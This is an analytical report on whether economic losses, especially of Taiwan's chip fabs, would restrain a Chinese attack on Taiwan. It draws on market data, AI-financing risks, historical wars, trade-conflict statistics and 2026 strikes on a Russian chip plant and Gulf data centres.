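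This finding suggests that Beijing can use tension to hurt Taiwanese companies while Chinese companies suffer less. That is one of the less costly options that might replace an attack, so the finding does not support the case for self-deterrence.

Markets reacted only slightly when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that shares in TSMC and Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, each fell 2.4 percent on August 2 in anticipation of her arrival. According to South China Morning Post's *US, global stock markets fall amid heightened US-China tensions*, Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and Micron each lost more than 1 percent, and ASML and two other Dutch makers of chip equipment lost between 3 and 4 percent. But investors bought shares in Chinese chipmakers because they expected those companies to benefit from a "chip war boom", according to *Nancy Pelosi’s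 visit to Taiwan was great news for China’s chip sector* (Lau, 2022). At least one Chinese industry might therefore gain from a conflict that hurt the rest.

In *Nancy Pelosi's Visit to Taiwan and Stock Indices Responses*, Joshi and Aggarwal used 150 earlier trading days to estimate how each country's share index normally moves with world share prices. They then predicted each index's daily returns from ten trading days before the visit to ten after, and treated the difference between actual and predicted returns as the effect of the visit. On August 2, Hong Kong's index fell 3.5 percent more than predicted and Shanghai's fell 1.6 percent more. No other market they studied, including Taiwan and the United States, showed a statistically significant change that day, and they concluded that the effect on Hong Kong and China was very short-lived.

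If this is right, the crisis hurt Chinese investors more than Taiwanese ones, the opposite of what He and colleagues found over many events. Their older study deserves more weight, because Joshi and Aggarwal examined a single event and one of their tables gives two different sets of results for both Germany and France. Their result for Taiwan, a gain of 0.06 percent, is also hard to reconcile with a 2.4 percent fall in the shares of TSMC, the largest company on the Taiwanese market.

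Distant wars can also move Taiwanese share prices. *Geo-political Risks and Foreign Institutional Investors*, by Chang, Chiang and colleagues, compares Taiwanese companies that had many foreign shareholders with companies that had few. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, returns were 0.41 percentage points lower in the first group, and foreign institutions cut their holdings in it by about 15 percent. Foreign investors were therefore leaving months before Pelosi's visit. Goldman Sachs estimated in late June that they had sold $31 billion of Taiwanese shares since the start of the year, according to Fortune.

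### Why calm markets prove little

A share price reflects both how likely investors think a disaster is and how bad they think it would be. If investors believed a war would make TSMC's shares worthless, a 2.4 percent fall would match a rise of 2.4 percentage points in the chance of war. If they believed a war would halve the price, the same fall would match a rise of 4.8 points. The price alone cannot show which they believed, so the small movements of August 2022 do not mean investors expected a war to do little damage.

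In *The Pricing of Geopolitical Tensions over a Century*, Gonçalves, Melone and Ricciardi (2026) used almost 100 years of data and measured tension by how often newspapers wrote about it. They found that threats of conflict affect where investors and companies put their money, and that high threat levels predict higher later returns on a country's shares, as compensation for the risk. The link with actual attacks and wars was weaker and less stable.

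But investors can react to a threat more easily than they can price it correctly. No war has closed the world's leading-edge fabs, so investors have no precedent from which to estimate the probability or cost of a closure. *Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* (2026), a study of funds that invest in Taiwan, points out that the usual measure of risk, how widely returns vary around their average, is a poor guide to unlikely but severe events.

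The argument for self-deterrence can also become circular when it relies on calm markets. Many investors stay calm because they think a war would be too costly for China to start, so their calm is not independent evidence that China will not attack.

### How a loss of chips could become a debt crisis

Investors have more at stake in Taiwan's chips than they did in 2022, because technology companies have since borrowed heavily to build AI data centres. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others.

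The Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers now have more than $4 trillion of debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, which are promises, such as long leases and guarantees, that a company does not list among its debts.

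Some of the financing is circular because suppliers support their own customers. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia, which has promised to back other companies in the AI supply chain. If one of those companies fails, Nvidia could lose a customer and have to pay part of that customer's bills.

If Taiwan's fabs stopped, investors would first sell shares in Nvidia and other companies whose chips TSMC makes. Developers would delay or cancel data centres that they could not fill with processors. Many of these projects belong to separate companies that were set up to borrow the money and rely on rent from the finished data centre to repay it. Without that rent, lenders would turn to the hyperscalers' guarantees, and similar projects would find it harder to borrow. Investors who had bought AI shares with borrowed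 money would have to sell other assets to repay their own lenders. The Bank of England thinks that in a severe shock these assets could include government bonds, which would raise governments' borrowing costs when they needed to borrow.

A chip shortage would also help some borrowers. Computing power would become scarce, so companies with working data centres could charge more for it. Debts on finished data centres might become safer, while debts on half-built ones might go unpaid. The Bank of England's warnings are an imperfect guide to the loss of Taiwan's fabs because they mostly concern AI earning less than investors expect, which would hurt both groups of borrowers.

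Falls in AI shares during 2026 caused less trouble than these fears might suggest. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American index dominated by technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Prices then partly recovered, and other markets suffered little. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports that a sharp fall in July also did not spread to core markets, even though investors who had to repay loans made it worse.

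However, those falls came from doubts about the future of AI, and investors could regain their confidence within days, but not if the fabs would be out of action for years. In a harsher scenario the Bank described in July, a fall in AI shares spreads from the United States and lowers British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

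Governments are also less able to cushion an economic shock than they once were. The Bank of England notes that public debt has risen relative to GDP around the world, and that the conflict in the Middle East has pushed up energy prices and interest rates. Bloomberg's model of a war may understate the financial damage because it includes a jump in share-price volatility like the one in 2022, before most of the AI borrowing took place.

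### How the shock would reach China

American companies issued most of the AI shares and debt at risk, and China's government limits how freely its citizens can invest abroad. A crash would therefore affect China mainly in ways other than investment losses.

The largest loss would probably be in exports. American and European households whose savings had shrunk would buy fewer Chinese goods, and companies would put off buying machinery. Weak demand at home would leave Chinese factories with few other customers. This loss does not depend on sanctions, so it is part of L, the attacker's own loss.

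Frozen assets count as part of R, the retaliation that an attacker expects. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, and China's official reserves are worth more than $3 trillion. Beijing might doubt that Western governments would freeze so much, since doing so could discourage other countries from holding dollars and euros. But a freeze would make a panic inside China harder to manage, because the central bank uses those reserves to support the currency.

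Chinese consumer confidence could also collapse. Households have already lost much of their wealth in the property slump. If they expected a long war, they would spend less and try to move money abroad.

China has unusually strong tools against a financial panic. Capital controls make it hard to take money out of the country. The state can order the largest banks, which it owns, to keep lending to companies that would otherwise fail, and can tell state funds to buy shares. In Joshi and Aggarwal's study, Hong Kong's market, where foreigners can trade freely, fell more than twice as far as Shanghai's. Capital controls might explain some of that gap, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single day's figures in a flawed study.

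These tools have limits. From mid-2014 to early 2017, China's foreign exchange reserves fell by about $1 trillion, largely because companies and individuals moved money abroad despite capital controls. A state bank can keep a phone factory open with new loans, but it cannot replace missing processors or foreign customers. The government would spread the loss over many years and pass it on to savers and taxpayers.

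A loss spread over time may also deter less, because impatient leaders would care less about a slow decline than about a sudden crash. And if state funds prop up share prices, leaders lose one of the clearest warnings that an attack would cause large economic losses.

### Who would lose more in a crash?

The United States would almost certainly lose more than China in share value, since most of TSMC's largest customers are American. Many American households own shares, and spending on data centres has helped the American economy grow. China's technology companies are worth much less and have fewer of the best AI chips.

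China probably has more output to lose than the United States. In Bloomberg's model of a year-long blockade, China's loss in dollars is almost twice America's. The model does not include an AI crash. If such a crash did no further harm to China, it would have to reduce American GDP by another 2.7 percent, on top of the 3.2 percent in the model, to make the two losses equal in dollars.

A crash that large is possible. In the Bank of England's scenario, Britain loses up to 2.2 percent of its GDP, largely because of events in the United States, which has far more invested in AI. Even then, the United States would have lost 5.9 percent of its GDP and China 8.9 percent. China's loss would also grow, since a deeper American recession would further reduce Chinese exports.

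A possible crash matters most if the attacker's main aim is to hurt the United States. If a crash made the two countries' losses equal, China would need to care only slightly more about America's losses than its own for an attack to seem worthwhile, instead of almost twice as much, before counting any further retaliation. The AI boom may therefore have made the economic shock larger but less of a deterrent to a government with that aim.

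## Historical comparisons: whether trade has restrained war

Models and share prices give some idea of what an attack on Taiwan would cost. Researchers have tried to judge whether such a cost would stop a government by comparing past crises, studying wars between trading partners and running statistical tests on thousands of pairs of countries. Nearly all of this work concerns decisions to start a conflict, so it is much less relevant to a decision to destroy a factory once fighting has begun.

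### Comparing past crises

In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (*Review of International Political Economy*, February 2026), Pham and Scholten compared all international crises to see which escalated. They distinguish ordinary trade from value-chain trade, in which materials, parts and tools cross borders to make a finished product. They expect value-chain trade to be a much stronger deterrent because, as Brooks had pointed out, a conqueror cannot capture the foreign links of the chain. By this reasoning, a country that exports $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics is safer than one that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel.

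Their method, qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), identifies combinations of conditions that regularly occur with an outcome. A researcher records whether each condition was present in each case, groups the cases that have the same combination, and checks how often the outcome followed. If a condition makes no difference, the researcher drops it. The figures below are invented for illustration.

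| Value-chain trade | Ordinary trade | Crises | Ended without fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 10 | 9 |
| High | Low | 5 | 5 |
| Low | High | 20 | 11 |
| Low | Low | 25 | 13 |

Of the 15 crises where value-chain trade was high, 14 ended without fighting, and the level of ordinary trade hardly mattered. The researcher would therefore drop ordinary trade and report that high value-chain trade was almost always enough for a peaceful ending. The result's "consistency", the share of high value-chain trade crises that ended peacefully, is 93 percent. Its "coverage", the share of peaceful endings that happened where value-chain trade was high, is only 37 percent. The other 24 of the 38 happened where value-chain trade was low and so need another explanation.

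QCA can handle causes that work only in combination, but it does not estimate how much each extra dollar of trade reduces the risk of war. The results can also depend on where the researcher draws the line between high and low. If a slightly lower line put two more crises in the "high" group, and both had ended in fighting, consistency would fall from 93 to 82 percent.

Pham and Scholten conclude that value chains make conflict less likely "on the whole", and that bringing production home can unintentionally make it more likely. Their finding supports the idea that an attacker's own losses can restrain it, but many countries that share value chains are also rich democracies or allies, which gives them other reasons not to fight. China and Taiwan are not allies, and China is not a democracy, so the average result may not apply to them.

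### The network behind TSMC

The study's main example is the chip industry. Pham and Scholten think the term "silicon shield" gives TSMC too much of the credit for restraining China. They prefer "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields. The industry needs each of several companies, none of which is sufficient alone. TSMC needs ASML's machines, which need light sources from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss, both German companies. Chip designers need software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

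They support the claim with a thought experiment in which TSMC can make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone. China would then have a reason to invade, because it could seize the fabs, run them and reach the technological frontier at once.

Under the earlier rule, TSMC's importance determines how much China loses in each year without Taiwanese chips, and the foreign network affects how many years the loss lasts. In the invented example, the attacker loses 10 units for each year without chips. It would lose 5 and invade if captured fabs could restart after six months, but would lose 60 and hold back if they stayed shut for six years. The network can therefore matter more than TSMC itself, but only because TSMC's chips are so valuable.

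Part of this restraint is deterrence by punishment, because while the fighting itself would stop some supplies, others would stop only if foreign governments or companies refused to sell. Pham and Scholten accept that for measures short of invasion, governments would have to signal clearly which Chinese actions would bring retaliation. If Beijing expected the suppliers to resume sales after a year, the network would restrain it much less.

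The suppliers' governments do not always agree. Farrell (2026) reports in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* that the US Congress is advancing the MATCH Act, a bill that would stop ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling even their less advanced lithography machines to China. Beijing might respond by withholding rare earths, and Europe dislikes being caught between Washington and Beijing. Pham and Scholten warn that if the alliance between Europe and the United States breaks down, the restraint on China will too.

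Scholars also disagree about why China is trying to escape this dependence. Pham and Scholten mainly blame American export controls. Solingen, a political scientist, thinks Xi's policy of making China as self-reliant as possible provoked the United States and its allies into reacting. If Solingen is right, relaxing the controls would restore less of China's dependence than Pham and Scholten hope. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have its own working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030, so its dependence on the network could start to weaken within a few years.

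### Europe in 1914

The First World War is the usual counterexample to the idea that trade prevents war. Trade had grown quickly in the decades before 1914, and Britain was Germany's largest export market.

German leaders knew that a war could cost them much of their overseas trade. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, changed the plan for invading France so that German troops would not enter the Netherlands. He wanted imports to keep reaching Germany through Dutch ports if Britain imposed a blockade. He weighed the expected losses against the growth of the Russian army, which German planners feared would be too strong to defeat by about 1917. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also hoped until the last days of the crisis that Britain would stay out.

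Moltke thus foresaw the loss of trade and looked for a way to fight that would reduce it. A Chinese government that feared losing Taiwan's chips might likewise choose a quarantine that lets chip shipments through.

On August 3, 1914, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told Parliament that the country would suffer little more by fighting than by standing aside, because a war on the continent would ruin its trade there anyway. The government also feared that Germany would dominate Europe, and it had a treaty obligation to Belgium. Since staying neutral would not save most of this trade, the trade gave Britain little reason to stay out of the war. Washington would face a similar choice if China attacked Taiwan and the fabs stopped, because it would lose the chips whether or not it fought.

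The First World War is weaker evidence that trade does not restrain war than it first appears. It began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, whose trade had fallen a great deal since a tariff dispute broke out in 1906. Austria-Hungary had bought most of Serbia's exports before the dispute, but Serbia then found other customers. Germany and Britain traded far more with each other, but they entered the war because of commitments to other countries. Neither depended on the other for anything as hard to replace as a leading-edge chip.

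### Japan in 1941

Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the US government froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Britain took similar steps, as did the Dutch authorities, who controlled the oil fields of what is now Indonesia.

By the time Japan's leaders decided on war, they had already lost the trade that might have restrained them. The navy had enough oil for less than two years of fighting, and the stock shrank every day. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina before normal trade could resume. Japan's leaders weighed a war they might lose against giving up a decade of conquests, and they believed waiting would make their position worse.

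Pham and Scholten treat Japan's attack as an example of the old logic of conquest, in which an invader that takes the territory also gets the resource. Japan captured the oil fields in early 1942 and repaired much of the damage that the retreating Dutch and British had done. But American submarines later sank so many tankers that hardly any of the oil reached Japan by early 1945. Japanese planners had forecast much smaller shipping losses. A conqueror gains little from a resource it can extract but cannot bring home, and leaders who want a war may underestimate this problem.

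Cutting China off from chips would probably create less urgency than the oil embargo did. A fleet that has burned its oil has to stay in port, but missiles, factories and data centres can keep using the chips they already contain. China would fall behind gradually, which would give its leaders more time to look for alternatives. Even so, the case fits Copeland's view that dependence restrains a state only while it expects trade to continue.

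### Russia in 2022

Russia had a great deal of trade to lose when it invaded Ukraine. Europe bought roughly half of Russia's oil exports and most of its gas exports, and oil and gas provided about 45 percent of Russian federal revenue in 2021.

Vladimir Putin had reasons to expect that most of this trade would survive. European governments had responded to the seizure of Crimea in 2014 with limited sanctions, and European companies then helped finance a new gas pipeline from Russia. Russia also had more than $600 billion in reserves to cushion the shock. Putin weighed the expected losses against control over Ukraine, which was moving closer to the West and whose people he had described in 2021 as one people with the Russians.

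Pham and Scholten say that Russia redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption. This is true of oil, which tankers could take to India and China instead. Gas was harder to redirect because the pipelines led to Europe, and in 2023 the state gas company Gazprom made its first annual loss in more than 20 years. The Russian government could bear that loss and continued the war.

They also argue that the invasion does not count against their theory, because Moscow wanted traditional resources such as oil, gas and farmland, which a conqueror can use. However, it is too easy to decide after a war that the two sides had the wrong kind of trade. Russia also depended on Western electronics, aircraft parts and machine tools, none of which it could obtain by conquering Ukraine.

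An earlier episode is closer to the chip case, because the attacker depended on its target for a complex input that it could not quickly replace. In 2014 the Russian navy relied on a Ukrainian factory for the gas turbines that powered its new frigates. Russia seized Crimea anyway, Ukraine stopped its military exports to Russia, and several of the ships were years late. But far less was at stake, since a shortage of turbines delays a few warships while a shortage of chips would close factories across the economy.

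Russia's energy trade also differs from China's chip trade because Russia was the seller. A seller that loses a customer can look for another, even if it has to accept a lower price, but a manufacturer without an essential part may have nothing to sell. The Russian case is a better guide to China's likely loss of exports to Europe and the United States. Chinese leaders might hope, as Putin did, that their customers would be unwilling to give up the trade.

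### What the statistics show

Over the long run, trade has grown while wars have become rarer. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) puts trade mostly between 5 and 12 percent of world output from 1850 to 1959, and between 12 and 25 percent since then. But nuclear weapons and lasting alliances also spread after 1945, so trade may not be the reason wars became rarer. The pattern is also uneven. In *Trade in the shadow of war*, Thoenig (2024) notes that trade and conflict both fell between the world wars, and that there is no clear sign of fewer conflicts after 1990, when trade grew dramatically.

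Researchers can learn more by comparing pairs of countries. In 1999 John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs that traded more had fewer conflicts. Katherine Barbieri found the opposite in studies from 1996 and 2002. Distance may partly explain the disagreement. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and also have more to fight about, such as borders, so trade can appear to cause conflict if a researcher ignores distance. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig point out in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008) that Barbieri did not control for distance.

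Another explanation they offer is that two kinds of trade have opposite effects. Trade between two countries raises the cost of a war between them, while trade with the rest of the world lowers it by making each less dependent on the other. In their theory, leaders bargain over a dispute without knowing how well the other side expects to do in a war. Each may exaggerate its prospects to win concessions, and sometimes the bluffing ends in war. The higher the combined cost of war for the two countries, the more careful they are to reach a deal.

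To test this, Martin and colleagues used data on military conflicts from 1950 to 2000, with almost 224,000 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year. They then calculated how likely a conflict would have been in 2000 if trade had still been at its 1970 level. The results for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart were:

| Trade assumed for 2000 | Average probability of a conflict |
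|---|---|
| Actual levels | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with the rest of the world at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Growing trade between neighbours thus reduced the risk slightly, but their growing trade with everyone else increased it by more. Together, these changes raised the risk from 3.67 to 4.46 percent, or by about a fifth. The effect was much smaller for countries between 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres apart and almost disappeared beyond that.

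For these percentages, Martin and colleagues counted displays of force as well as wars, so a large Chinese exercise meant to intimidate Taiwan could qualify as a conflict. When they counted only wars with at least 1,000 military deaths, both kinds of trade still had the predicted effects. They measured trade by its total value, so a dollar of steel counts as much as a dollar of lithography optics. Their results therefore cannot confirm or refute Pham and Scholten's claim about value chains.

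The finding that trade between two countries discourages conflict between them matters most for self-deterrence, but it is the less secure of the two results. It was only weakly significant in the main test. It disappeared when the researchers looked at changes over time within each pair of countries, and they blame this on poor trade data for countries in conflict. It returned in a more elaborate test that left out the United States, Japan and the European Union countries, among others.

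In his 2024 review, Thoenig describes a dilemma for governments. Buying more from a rival makes war less likely but increases the harm a country would suffer if war came. If the country finds other suppliers, it reduces that harm but also weakens the restraint on war. American subsidies for new fabs and China's drive for self-sufficiency both involve this trade-off. If each side sees the other's precautions as a sign of hostility, it has a reason to take more precautions itself.

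### How much lost trade adds to the cost of war

Self-deterrence requires war to interrupt trade, and the evidence that it does is fairly strong. Thoenig reports that Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor found that war between 1870 and 1997 reduced trade between enemies by 85 percent and trade with neutral countries by 12 percent. Trade took about ten years to recover. Research on the period since 1950 found that trade fell less between enemies, by about 38 percent, and did not fall with other countries, partly because the research included minor disputes and excluded the world wars.

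Lost trade is usually a smaller burden than the war itself. Glick and Taylor estimated that the Second World War cost the countries that fought it the equivalent of 6.6 percent of GDP every year, permanently, and that lost trade cost them another 2.5 percent. A government prepared to accept the deaths and destruction may not be deterred by a further loss about a third as large.

Taiwan's chips could be an exception, since losing them would stop production of much more valuable goods. This matters most when the attacker expects a quick victory with few casualties, because the lost chips may then be the largest loss it has to consider. A government that expects a long war with the United States has much worse losses to fear.

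### Crises that never began

A study limited to crises can miss trade's restraining effect if trade keeps quarrels from becoming crises. Suppose that 100 quarrels arise between countries that trade heavily and another 100 between countries that do not. In the first group, 20 quarrels become crises and 10 of those end in war. In the second, 60 become crises and 30 end in war. Half of the crises in each group end in war, so a researcher who looked only at crises would conclude that trade makes no difference, even though the countries that trade heavily fought a third as many wars.

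Famous wars give an even more one-sided picture, because historians write far more about 1914 than about the years when European governments settled their disputes. If Chinese leaders have ever considered an attack on Taiwan and rejected it because of the chips, they may have left no public record. Pham and Scholten found a restraining effect even among crises, so this problem does not undermine their conclusion. Value chains may also have prevented other crises, which their data do not include.

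Peace may also depend on concessions that the data do not record. In Thoenig's simulations, the probability of war is usually tiny, but the concessions countries make to avoid it can be large. If fear of losing the fabs led Taipei or Washington to give in to Beijing's political demands, researchers would count the result as a peaceful settlement.

Peace can also lead to trade, because countries that expect peace trade more. The conflict that began in 2014 reduced Russia's share of Ukraine's exports from 25.7 percent in 2012 to 9.9 percent in 2016. Someone who looked only at the trade in 2016 and the invasion in 2022 might conclude that low trade had made the invasion more likely.

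Martin and colleagues tried to deal with this by using trade figures from four years before each conflict. In a more elaborate test, they also used changes in trade that had little to do with relations between the two countries, such as those caused by European tariff cuts for poor countries. These methods help, but four years may be too short if a government prepares for war over a decade. If China stopped buying Taiwanese chips, for example, it would have less to lose from a war, but stopping might itself be part of preparing for one.

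## Attacks on chip and computing sites since 2023

Two recent wars show how governments treat chip and computing sites once fighting has begun, a subject the historical studies hardly cover. Ukraine has repeatedly attacked a Russian plant that makes chips for missiles. Iran has struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which cut chipmakers off from about a third of the world's helium.

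### A Russian missile-chip plant

Kremniy El is a chip plant in Bryansk, a Russian city about 100 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. In 2023 The Moscow Times reported that the plant had 1,700 staff and an annual output of 3.9 billion roubles, or about $40 million. According to local media, 94 percent of that output went to Russia's Defence Ministry, including parts for Kalibr cruise missiles and Pantsir air-defence systems.

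Tsybulska writes in *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory*, an opinion article in the Kyiv Independent, that the plant mass-produced chips at 500 nanometres, roughly the world standard of the mid-1990s. Missiles do not need newer chips. Tsybulska ranks the plant as the ministry's second-largest Russian supplier of microelectronics and lists the arms makers Almaz-Antey and Tactical Missile Weapons Corporation among its main customers.

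The plant caught fire on the night of August 30, 2023, during a wave of drone attacks on several Russian regions. Just over a week later, the regional governor, Alexander Bogomaz, reported a brief fire in an office building at an unnamed industrial site, with no casualties. Russian news channels on Telegram identified the site as Kremniy El, but The Moscow Times could not verify this.

An attack on January 24, 2025, stopped production. The plant's press service told the Russian state news agency TASS that six drones had damaged production facilities and a warehouse but caused no casualties, according to The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025). The plant evidently recovered, since Tsybulska writes that none of the drone attacks did critical damage.

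On March 10, 2026, Ukraine hit the Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk with Storm Shadow cruise missiles. Tsybulska counts this as at least the seventh attack on the plant since 2022. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that, according to Ukraine's Defence Ministry, the missiles had damaged production facilities at "a key supplier of microchips for Russian precision weapons". Bogomaz called the strike an "inhumane act" of terror and said it had killed six people and injured 42. Tsybulska gives an official death toll of seven. Frontliner's *Armed Forces of Ukraine strike Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk* claims that dozens of workers may have died and that Russia is hiding the true scale of the damage.

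Most of the information about the damage comes from Ukraine. Its General Staff said the strike had hit the main production building and that the plant was no longer operating, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months* (2026). A week after the strike, the Polish think tank OSW noted in *Ukraine launches massed drone attacks on Russia. Day 1483 of the war* (2026) that nobody had yet published satellite images confirming this. Tsybulska later cited images showing at least five hits on the main building.

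The General Staff expected production to stop for about six months. Analysts at the Ukrainian website Defence Express expected recovery to take years, and Tsybulska points out that sanctions prevent Russia from ordering new equipment. Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike* reports that Atesh, a Ukrainian partisan group, said in about April that the plant was trying to resume production but had not yet done so. It is unclear whether the plant was running again in September, when the six months ended.

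Ukraine has also tried to hit Mikron, Russia's largest chip plant, on the edge of Moscow. Drone attacks in May and July 2025 had no effect, according to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal.

### Why Ukraine had nothing to lose

In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC took in as much revenue about every two hours as Kremniy El did in a year. Almost all of Kremniy El's chips went into Russian weapons, so no factory in Ukraine or the countries that arm it relied on them. The attacker's own loss (L in the rule for deciding whether to attack) was therefore close to zero.

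R, the expected retaliation, was also small, because Russia had already been carrying out massed attacks on Ukrainian cities and power stations for years. Four days after the strike on Kremniy El, Russia launched 430 drones and 68 missiles at Ukraine in one attack, by the Ukrainian air force's count. But the strike probably added little to what Ukraine would have suffered anyway.

Tsybulska accepts that losing one plant will not paralyse Russia's arms industry. Russia has stocks of components and smuggles in foreign chips, and Mikron can make some of the missing products. But the benefit, B, did not have to be large to justify the strike, because Ukraine was under missile attack and even a modest cut in Russian missile production was worthwhile.

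Ukraine's attacks therefore provide almost no evidence about self-deterrence, because there was no economic shock to deter Ukraine. They do show that being a chip plant gave Kremniy El no special protection. The plant's managers did not give up after the 2023 attacks, and in November 2024 they presented an 18.3 billion rouble development plan, equal to the value of almost five years of the plant's output.

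### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and against Gulf states that host American bases. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing division. RUSI describes the strikes as the first use of physical force against the public cloud, the shared computing services that companies and governments rent.

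Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, writes that Russia and Ukraine treated data centres as strategic targets from the start of their war. The data centres attacked in the Gulf were different because they belonged to a major American company and served customers across the region.

Accounts differ on what Iran meant to hit. AWS said that Iran had "directly struck" its two UAE sites, and that a drone had landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). RUSI attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. But Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out how such centres support enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). AWS declined to comment on the Fars claim.

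RUSI's researchers think it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and its drones could easily hit a building as large as a data centre. Iran's explanation is less convincing. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, but the researchers think Iran almost certainly did not know whether it used these sites. They suggest that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life there and hurt companies that support the American stock market. If they are right, Iran regarded the economic damage as a benefit of the attack.

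The later incidents in Bahrain are also unclear. On March 23 Amazon blamed a second disruption on drone activity in the area, but did not immediately say whether a drone had hit its site (Bensinger, 2026). At the start of April, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's premises after an Iranian attack, and a source told the Financial Times that Amazon's cloud operations had been damaged (Pattanaik, 2026). *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility for an attack on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) building in Bahrain.

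### The published target lists

Soon after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what the IRGC considered legitimate targets. The list included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and the chip designer Nvidia.

On March 31 the IRGC threatened 18 companies by name, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. The list included Nvidia, Intel, Apple, Microsoft, Google, Palantir and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The IRGC accused American technology and AI companies of helping to choose and track people for assassination. It said it would attack one of the listed companies' facilities for every further assassination in Iran from the evening of April 1, and told the companies' employees to stay away from work.

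Amazon was not among the 18 companies, although its Bahrain site was apparently damaged around the time the deadline passed. The lists are therefore a poor guide to individual attacks, but better evidence of how Iran justified itself. Iran presented the companies as part of the American and Israeli war effort, much as Ukraine had presented Kremniy El as part of Russia's, though Ukraine had far stronger evidence. Iran was not trying to cut the world's chip supply when it threatened Nvidia and Intel.

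### Effects on services and investment

The March strikes interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software in the region. AWS first called the disruption limited, but at the end of April it still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

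Some of the damage was permanent. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that are meant to back each other up. All three zones in the UAE region were damaged. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April, which was more than the backups could withstand and took the whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS announced on September 15 that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones.

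Most customers avoided the worst disruption because they had time to move their work to other regions. AWS had told them to do so after the first strikes, and most of those in Bahrain had moved before the second zone failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A company can copy its software to a data centre in another country within days or weeks, but chip buyers could not change manufacturers nearly as fast.

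Soliman argued in May that Iran had failed to scare investors. The Gulf still had cheap energy, state money and a good location, and the investment company Brookfield had confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead. Soliman relied partly on conversations with Gulf officials, who had reason to sound confident. He also acknowledged that the American cloud companies, which answer to shareholders, had mostly kept quiet about their plans, and that some were waiting to see what happened.

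By September the UAE was revising its plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest data-centre projects outside the United States, according to six people cited in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It was considering spreading out the buildings and putting some underground. G42 said the work was going to plan. So the attacks seem to have made Gulf data centres more expensive without stopping their construction.

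Iran lost very little by these attacks. American sanctions had long kept it from using AWS, and it was already at war with the United States. Gulf air defences reduced the damage but did not make further attacks pointless. By Soliman's figures, they stopped about 93 percent of Iran's ballistic missiles and 95 percent of its drones up to May 6, but Iran had fired more than 7,000 in total, so around 400 got through.

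### Hormuz as a test of restraint

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran had threatened for decades to close it in a war. Sceptics replied that Iran would hurt itself, because most of its own oil leaves by the same route. The argument that China would not attack Taiwan because it needs the chips is very similar.

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to "hostile" ships on the first day of the war. It laid mines, attacked vessels and told other ships to obtain a permit and follow a northern route, according to International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Status Today*. Iran thus tried to stop other countries' trade while continuing its own.

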